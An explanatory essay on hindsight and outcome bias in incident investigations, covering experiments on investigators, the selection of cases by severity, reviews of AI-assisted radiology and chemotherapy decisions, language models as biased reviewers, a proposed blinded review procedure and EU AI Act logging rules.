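Workplace guidance is often based on the assumption that structure protects investigators from bias. McNeill (2021), in *Cognitive bias and defending health and safety investigations*, quotes advice from Britain's Health and Safety Executive that an investigation should be "thorough and structured to avoid bias". *Understanding and Addressing Bias Evaluation Tool* (2022), from the Canadian standards organisation CSA Group, includes questions about whether an investigation programme addresses bias and defines it. An organisation could answer yes to both even if its programme had no effect on bias.

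The psychologist Carla MacLean has tested this assumption in simulated investigations. Her experiments test whether tools and training can protect an investigation from information that should not affect it. That information was a worker's or a machine's safety record rather than the outcome, and all the participants knew that something had gone wrong.

MacLean (2010), in *Investigating Industrial Investigators*, gave participants a report that either a worker or a tyre had a poor safety history. After reading about an incident that implicated both equally, they divided 100% of the cause among the worker, the tyre and other factors. Students who read about an unsafe worker assigned 58% to the worker and 32% to the tyre. Those who read about an unsafe tyre assigned 43% to the worker and 48% to the tyre.

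Some students also had a lesson on tunnel vision, the tendency to look for evidence that fits an early belief. The lesson helped those who had read about the unsafe worker, but those who had read about the unsafe tyre overcorrected and put too much of the cause on the worker in their final answers. MacLean suggests that they allowed for the tyre report but not for a general tendency to attribute accidents to people. A reviewer warned about hindsight bias may also correct by the wrong amount or for the wrong thing.

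The lesson also helped when MacLean repeated the experiment with 39 professional investigators. The effect of safety history differed significantly between trained and untrained investigators, but one of the four groups had only six members. The trained professionals assigned about 33% of the cause to factors other than the worker and the tyre, compared with 19% among the untrained. However, the trained group did not list significantly more possible causes. They may have become more cautious about blaming the two obvious causes without thinking of new ones.

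*An illusion of objectivity in workplace investigation* (2019) reports a later experiment that made the comparison missing from studies of agreement. Professionals and students searched a database of evidence about an industrial incident, some after reading that the worker or the equipment had a poor safety history. They recorded the incident's causes either on an open-ended form or on a common type of checklist, where investigators tick the substandard actions and conditions that seem to have contributed.

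People who used the checklist identified the causes less accurately than those who used the open form, and attributed more of the incident to the worker. Professionals who used the checklist also looked at fewer pieces of evidence, perhaps because ticking a box made them feel they had finished answering. Neither form removed the effect of safety history. This is evidence against one checklist rather than structured forms in general, but an organisation can't assume that a form reduces bias just because it looks systematic.

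Improving one step of an investigation may not improve its conclusion. In *Investigating Workplace Investigators*, MacLean and Schael had professionals and students separate facts from opinions in a witness statement, either before or after judging the likely causes of an event. Those who separated them first mistook fewer opinions for facts, but the order did not affect judgements of the witness's credibility or of the causes.

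*Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators* (MacLean and Dror, 2023) combined a new experiment with two earlier ones that used the same account of an incident, balanced between a worker and a tyre as possible causes. Professionals favoured the worker as the cause more strongly (d = 0.97) than lay people did (d = 0.32). Experience might justify some of the difference, because professionals may have met many real incidents in which human error played a part. But they were also confident that they had been objective, so they would be unlikely to ask for help with bias.

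Organisations can test their own forms in simulated investigations before adopting them. *Using simulated investigations for accident investigation studies* (Woodcock, 2005) compared simulated investigations with and without job aids, and participants accepted the method well. To test for outcome bias, an organisation would only have to vary the ending of the simulated incident.

### How hindsight enters written accounts

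A peer reviewer often relies on a report that someone else wrote after the event. Meuer (2022) notes that hindsight bias can appear in written work such as Wikipedia articles, and that a biased account can create or increase the bias in its readers. In one laboratory experiment, writers' hindsight bias carried over into their articles. Biased articles increased the bias even in readers who already knew about the event.

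Hindsight bias may depend on the kind of event. *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias* (Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier evidence of the bias in articles about disasters but not in articles about other events, such as elections. An incident report is more like the articles about disasters, since it explains how something went wrong.

An investigator might write that the doctor "ignored a sore calf" when the notes say only that the doctor recorded a sore calf and diagnosed pneumonia. A reviewer who reads the investigator's version first has already learned what to regard as important, so it is better to give reviewers the original notes before any summary. Deleting the patient's death from the summary would not be enough, because the writer may have chosen which facts to include with the death in mind.

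### How severity decides which cases get reviewed

Outcomes affect which cases are reviewed. Participants in the experiment by Lea and colleagues thought it more important to investigate an incident when the patient died. In the hypothetical hospital department described earlier, a committee that reviews only cases that ended in harm would never see 140 of the 200 careless decisions, however good its judgement.

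Reviewing only harmful cases also makes it hard to tell which features of a case contributed to the harm. Suppose no second doctor checked the diagnosis in 60% of the harmful cases. That suggests a cause only if second checks were more common in harmless cases. The committee can't know this without looking at harmless cases, and including some in the review would allow the comparison.

Baines (2015) compared patients who died in hospital with patients who went home alive. Studying deaths appeared to be an efficient way to find preventable harm, but some problems were underrepresented or missed. A hospital that sets its safety priorities from deaths alone may therefore neglect problems that injure patients without killing them.

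The reviewers in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* knew that every patient had died. The researchers acknowledged that this could lead reviewers to blame a death on an error that had not caused it. They argued that because this bias would inflate the number of preventable deaths, it strengthened their conclusion that such deaths were rare. That argument is reasonable for a hospital's overall rate, but it does not protect an individual doctor from having a patient's death wrongly called preventable.

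Gordon argues that surprising bad outcomes produce especially strong hindsight bias, and that organisations examine these outcomes most. If so, organisations that select cases by severity also select the ones reviewers are least able to judge fairly. But the evidence is mixed: Guilbault's meta-analysis found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones, and Gordon notes disputed evidence that a very surprising outcome can make people think nobody could have predicted it.

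The English framework lets hospitals choose many of their investigations by how much they expect to learn, which reduces selection by severity. It still requires an investigation when a death was more likely than not due to problems in care. Someone who knows the patient died must make that judgment before the investigation begins, with only part of the evidence.

### Asking why an action made sense

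Many safety practitioners would instead start by asking why the action made sense to the person at the time. Henriksen and Kaplan, in *Hindsight bias, outcome knowledge and adaptive learning*, warn that investigations anchored to the outcome may miss the complexity of the situation. In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that people do what seems reasonable given their goals, their knowledge and where their attention is, so investigators should reconstruct those before judging the action.

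In the clot case, the question leads the investigator to the fever, the cough and perhaps a busy ward, instead of the scan the doctor didn't order. The answer also helps with prevention, because disciplining this doctor will not stop the error from happening again if another doctor would have found the same evidence convincing.

There is little direct evidence that the question reduces bias. In the closest test, Kneer and Skoczeń asked about the farmer's reasons, and the ending still had a large effect on people's answers. However, participants only had to rate her reasons, whereas Arkes's neuropsychologists, who showed less bias, had to write reasons down. A review form should therefore have reviewers list the facts that supported the decision, not just say whether it was reasonable.

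The wording could also make reviewers too lenient, because it presupposes that the action made sense. Someone who skips a check to leave work early also has a reason, so any trial of the question should include cases in which someone made a poor decision.

Investigators usually ask the person involved what they thought at the time, but by then that person also knows the outcome. A doctor who has spent weeks thinking about a death may sincerely remember having worried about a clot, or having been sure it was pneumonia. Asking the doctor to go through the notes from before the death may help, since Davies found less hindsight bias when people could see what they had originally written.

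## Reviewing AI-assisted decisions

When a doctor has used an AI tool, the tool's output is additional evidence from before the outcome. A saved copy, unlike the doctor's memory, does not change once the outcome is known. But a reviewer who knows the outcome may also know whether the tool was right, which the doctor did not know when making the decision. Suppose a radiologist reads brain scans with software that either flags a possible bleed or displays an "all clear". A reviewer who learns that a patient had a bleed also learns that the flag was correct or that the all clear was wrong.

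| For a patient who had a bleed | Radiologist followed the output | Radiologist overrode the output |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flagged a bleed | Bleed found, seldom reviewed | Bleed missed, looks like ignoring a warning |
| Tool displayed "all clear" | Bleed missed, looks like blind trust | Bleed found, seldom reviewed |

A committee that reviews only missed bleeds sees no cases in which following the AI tool, or overriding it, led to a correct diagnosis. It may tell a radiologist who followed the tool to trust it less and one who overrode it to trust it more.

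Some criticism of overriding a flag is fair. The flag is joint information in Baron and Hershey's sense, because both the radiologist and the reviewer know about it. It gave the radiologist a reason to look at the scan again, and the strength of that reason depends on how often the tool's flags are correct. The reviewer also knows that this flag was correct, but that is outcome knowledge, and the reviewer should not hold it against the radiologist.

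### Mock jurors and missed findings

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge a radiologist accused of missing an abnormality. People considered the radiologist more culpable if an AI system had detected the abnormality, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Bernstein said that missing an abnormality the AI had detected could be worse for the radiologist than missing it without AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* adds that mock jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable when the radiologist and the AI had agreed.

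Telling jurors the AI's error rates also reduced how liable they thought the radiologist was. This is reasonable if the rates show that most flags are false alarms, because overriding a flag is then usually correct. Kneer and Skoczeń found a similar effect when they gave people an expert's figure for the risk of a flood. But the rates might also make jurors more lenient towards a radiologist who had plainly not looked at the scan properly.

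Bernstein's team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint of a study later published in *Nature Health*, 282 mock jurors read about a 50-year-old with acute neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage.

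The share of jurors who sided with the patient was 74.7% (106 of 142) when they read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's output, and 52.9% (74 of 140) when they read that the radiologist had first interpreted the scan alone and then again with the AI's output. The difference is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 11 to 33).

Two readings are arguably more careful than one, so the jurors' leniency may have been a fair response to better practice. The experiment cannot show whether they were responding to the second reading itself or to the radiologist having reached a conclusion before seeing the AI's output. It is also unknown whether a double reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality too, as the medical news site AJMC (2026) reports.

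However jurors view it, a double reading helps a later review because it records the radiologist's judgement before the AI could influence it. In another AJMC article (2026), Bernstein says his group found that a mistaken AI output can lead radiologists to misread scans they had read correctly without it.

### Accepting and rejecting advice about treatment

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an earlier experiment on treatment advice. It recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356; most of the others were excluded because they failed comprehension checks. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI system with regulatory approval had recommended either the standard dose or five times as much, and her physician had accepted or rejected the recommendation.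 Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They also gave the case to 248 German physicians, who imagined being the independent medical expert in a lawsuit because German courts rely heavily on such experts. This is the closest experiment so far to professional review of an AI-assisted decision.

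| AI's advice and physician's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' rating of 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint on a seven-point scale.)

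In every group, the physician who rejected advice to give the standard dose received the lowest rating. That physician both went against the AI and gave a non-standard dose, so measuring the effect of the AI's advice requires comparing physicians who gave the same dose. In 2020, the AI's support raised the rating by 1.22 points for both the standard dose (5.77 compared with 4.55) and the non-standard dose (5.09 compared with 3.87). Among Americans in 2023, it raised both ratings by only 0.42 points.

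The pattern recurred in the American results, which Tacconelli and colleagues describe as a replication, but the effect of the AI's support was about two-thirds smaller. Attitudes to AI may have changed in three years, or the two survey companies may have recruited different kinds of people.

The German physicians rated the non-standard dose 0.76 points higher when the AI had recommended it (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 1.34). For the standard dose, the increase was 0.24 points and not statistically significant. This might mean professionals accept AI advice as a justification for unusual treatment but see little need for it when the treatment is ordinary. However, the difference between the two increases could be due to chance.

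Tacconelli and colleagues also conclude that the physicians judged accepting and rejecting non-standard advice as equally reasonable. That conclusion depends on their choice to ignore differences smaller than d = 0.5. The physicians' preference for accepting standard advice, which they treat as important, was only about d = 0.47. A preference of that size for accepting non-standard advice would have fallen within that limit.

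The patient was harmed in every version, so, as Tobia and colleagues point out, the AI's advice was wrong whenever the physician accepted it and correct whenever the physician rejected it. Participants were therefore more lenient, on the whole, towards physicians who followed bad advice than towards those who overrode good advice. They may believe that a reasonable physician follows an approved tool. They may also have blamed physicians who overrode the AI for failing to see that it was right, which only became clear afterwards. Versions in which the patient recovered could separate these explanations, but neither experiment included any, so neither measures outcome bias.

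No well-known study has tested outcome-blinded review, a consider-the-alternative instruction or a structured foreseeability question on AI-assisted decisions. Telling jurors the AI's error rates comes closest, because it gives them information about the advice's reliability. The double reading changed what the radiologist did, not how the jurors judged it.

### Why reviews find the AI's failures

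Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, distinguish errors that would not have happened without the AI from successes that would not have happened without it. A missed cancer routinely leads to a review, but few people have reason to investigate a correct diagnosis. In the paper's invented example, using AI causes 10 missed cancers per 1,000 patients and prevents 25. Reviewers discover 80% of the cases in which the AI caused a miss and 1% of those in which it prevented one. On average, they would record 8 failures and 0.25 successes per 1,000 patients, even though the AI prevented two and a half times as many misses as it caused.

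Hindsight bias can lead reviewers to attribute too many failures to the AI. To decide that the AI caused a miss, a reviewer has to judge that the doctor would have found the cancer without it. Lehner and Yeo expect experts to be overconfident in this judgment. In their example, the review committee concludes that the doctor would not have made the error without the AI, and then reprimands the doctor for deferring to it. The committee could test that conclusion by having other doctors read the scan without the AI's output.

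Outcomes also affect how much people trust a tool. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 people tried to identify pictures they had seen earlier. In each of 40 trials, participants chose a picture, received advice from an automated aid and made a final choice. They then learned whether they were right and rated their trust in the aid. Wrong advice reduced trust more when the final choice was also wrong, although the advice was no worse in those trials. A radiologist may trust a tool less after an incident, so interviewers should look for evidence of how the radiologist used it beforehand.

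### Language models as reviewers and redactors

A hospital might use a language model to review its files instead. A new session has no information about the outcome unless someone supplies it or the model's training data covered the incident. The hospital could also have the model assess the same file many times at little cost.

If the file includes the outcome, though, a model may be no less biased than a person. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) cites a 2024 replication of research on legal responsibility in which hindsight affected language models much more than people. The paper also cites a 2026 study in which models given complete clinical timelines shifted their answers in a way that suggested hindsight bias. Other biases are common too. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases in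 management decisions and found each bias in at least some models. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

Nakayashiki's own preregistered experiment tested 11 current models on a task similar to writing an incident report. In one part, a model read about an agent that had chosen the more reliable of two tools for a routine task, but the tool had failed by chance. The model then wrote a lesson based on the account. A new session of the same model received the lesson, a report of the failure and the full reliability record of both tools, and chose a tool for the next run.

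| What the new session read about the failed run | Chose the less reliable tool |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant note | 0.4% |
| A lesson written with the standard instruction | 11.6% |
| A lesson written after a reminder to judge the decision by what was known beforehand | 7.5% |
| A lesson written with the same instruction for successes and failures, and the option of recommending no change | 3.1% |

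Some of the switching may have been reasonable, because a recent failure can suggest that a tool has developed a fault. The standard lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points when the record ruled this out by stating that failures were independent of each other, and 18.1 points when the record did not state this. Nakayashiki calculated these effects after subtracting any difference that also appeared when the earlier run had succeeded.

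If the 0.4% for an irrelevant note is the baseline, the reminder removed about 37% of the excess and the more neutral instruction removed about 76%. The neutral instruction differed from the standard one in two ways, so it is unclear how much the "no change" option contributed. Adding that option to incident report forms would still be sensible, because if a form requires a recommendation after every harmful incident, reviewers will write one even when the decision was sound.

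The chance failure clearly affected later choices in six of the models, but the effect was below 10 points in the other five, so a hospital should test the particular model it plans to use. It could take 50 old files, give the model each one with a good ending and with a bad one in separate sessions, and compare the ratings. Separate sessions let the model rate each version independently, which a person who remembers the first version can't do. The hospital should also include versions with no ending as a foresight baseline.

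Language models could also help with redaction. The closest evidence comes from research on forecasting, where a system that searches the web about a past event can accidentally retrieve the outcome. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) used a language model to flag search results that revealed the answer. In one deliberately cautious check, about 80% of the forecasts removed had not benefited from such a leak. Losing a few forecasts matters little in an evaluation, but an overcautious redactor could delete the doctor's reasons. It is safer for a model to mark passages and a person to decide what to remove.

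The first step should be to check dates, as in redaction by hand. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a 2026 paper on the analysis of intensive care notes, warns that mentions of comfort-focused care, family meetings or bereavement support can reveal a patient's death. It recommends confirming that each note was written before the moment of prediction, and removing or flagging later notes that contain such mentions. It also suggests repeating the analysis without the last 24 hours of each admission, and again without the last 48. The paper acknowledges that this can discard important information, which in an incident review may include the record of the decision being reviewed.

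### A proposed procedure

The following proposed sequence combines the techniques for use with AI-assisted decisions. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the evidence for most steps comes from decisions made without AI.

1. Preserve the AI output as the decision-maker saw it. The record should include any score, highlighted area or warning, the software version, and whether the person had already reached a conclusion. Running the tool again later is not enough, because an update may have changed its output. Semelka's 31 radiologists could stand in for the original one because they read the same scan. For an AI-assisted decision, what the tool displayed is part of what the peers need to see.

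2. Remove the outcome and any later proof that the AI was right or wrong. Such proof includes a follow-up scan, a colleague's correction or a complaint to the software company. A coordinator from outside the department should remove these items by date and leave in the error rates that were known at the time. Gordon's radiologists classed fewer mammograms as missed cancers when they did not know they were reviewing them, but the study was small.

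3. Mix in harmless cases. Some should be cases in which the person followed correct advice, and others cases in which the person overrode wrong advice. Without them, reviewers can work out whether the AI was right from whether the person followed it. The evidence for mixing comes from reviews of X-rays and mammograms, and Lehner and Yeo's example adds a reason specific to AI.

4. Have at least two reviewers record their judgements independently. Each should read the file in the order in which the decision-maker received it, write down what they would have concluded, and then rate the decision. Two reviewers are a minimum because Ciatto's radiologists agreed little better than chance even when blinded. Recording an early judgement did not reliably protect later ones in Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, but it preserves a judgement made without outcome knowledge.

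5. Ask the same fixed questions about every file. Reviewers should answer them after recording their first rating, and may then change it.

6. Disclose the outcome and ask for a second rating. Before disclosure, reviewers should guess not only the outcome but also whether the AI was right. The committee should keep both ratings, because the outcome may add to a thin record, and have reviewers explain any change.

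For the fifth step, a form could ask:

- What did the AI output indicate, and how often was output of this kind known to be wrong?
- Which facts in the file supported following the output, and which supported overriding it?
- Assume the same decision was made. Which other conclusions, up to two, were realistic at the time, and what fact pointed to each?
- Could the person have checked the output in the time available?

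The question about error rates is based on the experiments by Bernstein's team and by Kneer and Skoczeń. The coordinator should supply the rate, since a reviewer's guess may be wrong. The questions about facts and alternatives are based on Arkes's and Sanna's experiments. No experiment has tested the question about time, but a rule that doctors must check every output has little effect if they have ten seconds per scan.

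A hospital that cannot manage the whole procedure should at least save the AI's output as it was displayed and obtain one blinded judgement. It can add cases that ended without harm or better questions later, but it may not be able to recover the display if it wasn't saved.

### A missed bleed

Suppose a hospital uses the tool on 1,000 brain scans, 20 of which show a bleed. The tool flags 90% of the scans with a bleed (its sensitivity) and gives the all clear to 95% of the scans without a bleed (its specificity).

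| | Flagged | All clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No bleed | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

A radiologist saw an all clear and reported no bleed, but the patient had one and is now severely disabled. The all clear is wrong for 2 of the 933 scans that receive it, or about 0.2%. The radiologist had good reason to think this patient's risk was low.

This does not settle whether the radiologist was at fault, because 0.2% is an average over all the scans with an all clear, and bleeds range from tiny to obvious. A radiologist who copied the tool's answer without looking at these scans would still be right 99.8% of the time. The figure is therefore evidence that trusting the tool was usually safe, but not that the radiologist read this scan with proper care.

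The figure also depends on how common bleeds are. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports on three such tools over more than 15 months of routine use in one city. Their sensitivity was about 93–97% and their specificity about 75–92%, so the invented tool is fairly realistic. But between 1.3% and 3.1% of their all clears were wrong, at least six times the rate in the example. This is mainly because between a fifth and a half of the scans showed a bleed, compared with 2% in the example. The coordinator should use a rate for patients like the one in the case rather than one from the tool's brochure.

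The error rate for flags is very different, because only 18 of the 67 flags are correct and the other 73% are false alarms. If the tool had flagged the scan and the radiologist had overridden it, a reviewer who knew about the bleed might still call that reckless. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* reports that residents missed 12 bleeds on emergency scans, 6 of which the AI had flagged. The AI had also flagged 101 scans without a bleed. If the residents had always deferred to its flags, they would have caught those 6 bleeds but also reported all 101 false alarms as bleeds.

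The hospital then shows the scan to 12 other radiologists, mixed in with their ordinary work and with the same all clear displayed. Five of them (42%) find the bleed. With only 12 readers, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from roughly 19% to 68%, so the share of similar radiologists who would miss this bleed might be anywhere from about one in three to four in five.

Even an exact detection rate wouldn't settle whether the radiologist was at fault. As with Semelka's disputed scan, the committee would still have to decide how common a miss must be to count as acceptable. The seven who missed it may all have trusted the tool too much, and a radiologist who missed a bleed that nearly everyone else finds may have been interrupted by an emergency. The committee therefore has to combine the detection rate, which measures what peers do given the same information, with evidence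 of how the original radiologist worked.

A second panel of different radiologists who read the scan without the AI output would help show whether the tool contributed to the miss.

| Found the bleed with the all clear displayed | Found it without any AI output | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 12 | 9 of 12 | The false all clear led some readers to miss the bleed |
| 5 of 12 | 5 of 12 | The bleed is hard to see, and the tool made little difference |
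| 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 | The bleed is easy to see, so the original miss needs another explanation |

In the first row, the hospital should look at how it uses the tool. It could have radiologists record a reading before they see the output, as in Bernstein's double-read experiment. It should not judge the original radiologist against the second panel's 75%, because that radiologist had the tool's all clear on the screen. The panel that saw the same output is a fairer comparison, though the second panel's result is more useful for judging the tool's effect.

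Twelve readers per panel are too few to establish that effect. A difference as large as that between 5 and 9 out of 12, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in five (p = 0.21). If the true detection rates were 42% and 75%, the hospital would need about 30 readers in each panel to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few hospitals can spare that many readers, but several that use the same tool could share the work.

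The hospital could halve the number of readers by having the same people read the scan first without the AI's output and then with it. This would show directly how many changed a correct answer to a wrong one. However, the output may influence people who have already given an answer less than people who see it first. If the original radiologist saw the all clear first, the second reading would not reproduce that radiologist's task.

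### Records required by the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act would require organisations to keep some of the records this procedure needs. Its record-keeping rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices and systems used to select job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the company that provides a system and the organisation that uses it to each keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

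Six months may be too short, because a patient can complain long after a scan. The Act also does not generally require a log to reproduce what the user saw on screen. A log might record that the system processed a scan at 14:05 but not that it showed an all clear, so a hospital would have to check what its supplier's logs contain.

The Act's incident reports would help less. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or 10 days if someone has died. For medical devices, which already have their own reporting rules, this duty covers only breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, so it would not normally cover a missed bleed. Incident reports are also filed only after harm, so the committee would have to get the harmless cases it needs from the routine logs.

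These duties are not yet in force. The 2026 amendments moved the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until then, a hospital that wants its scan-reading tool to save every output will have to require that in its contract with the supplier.
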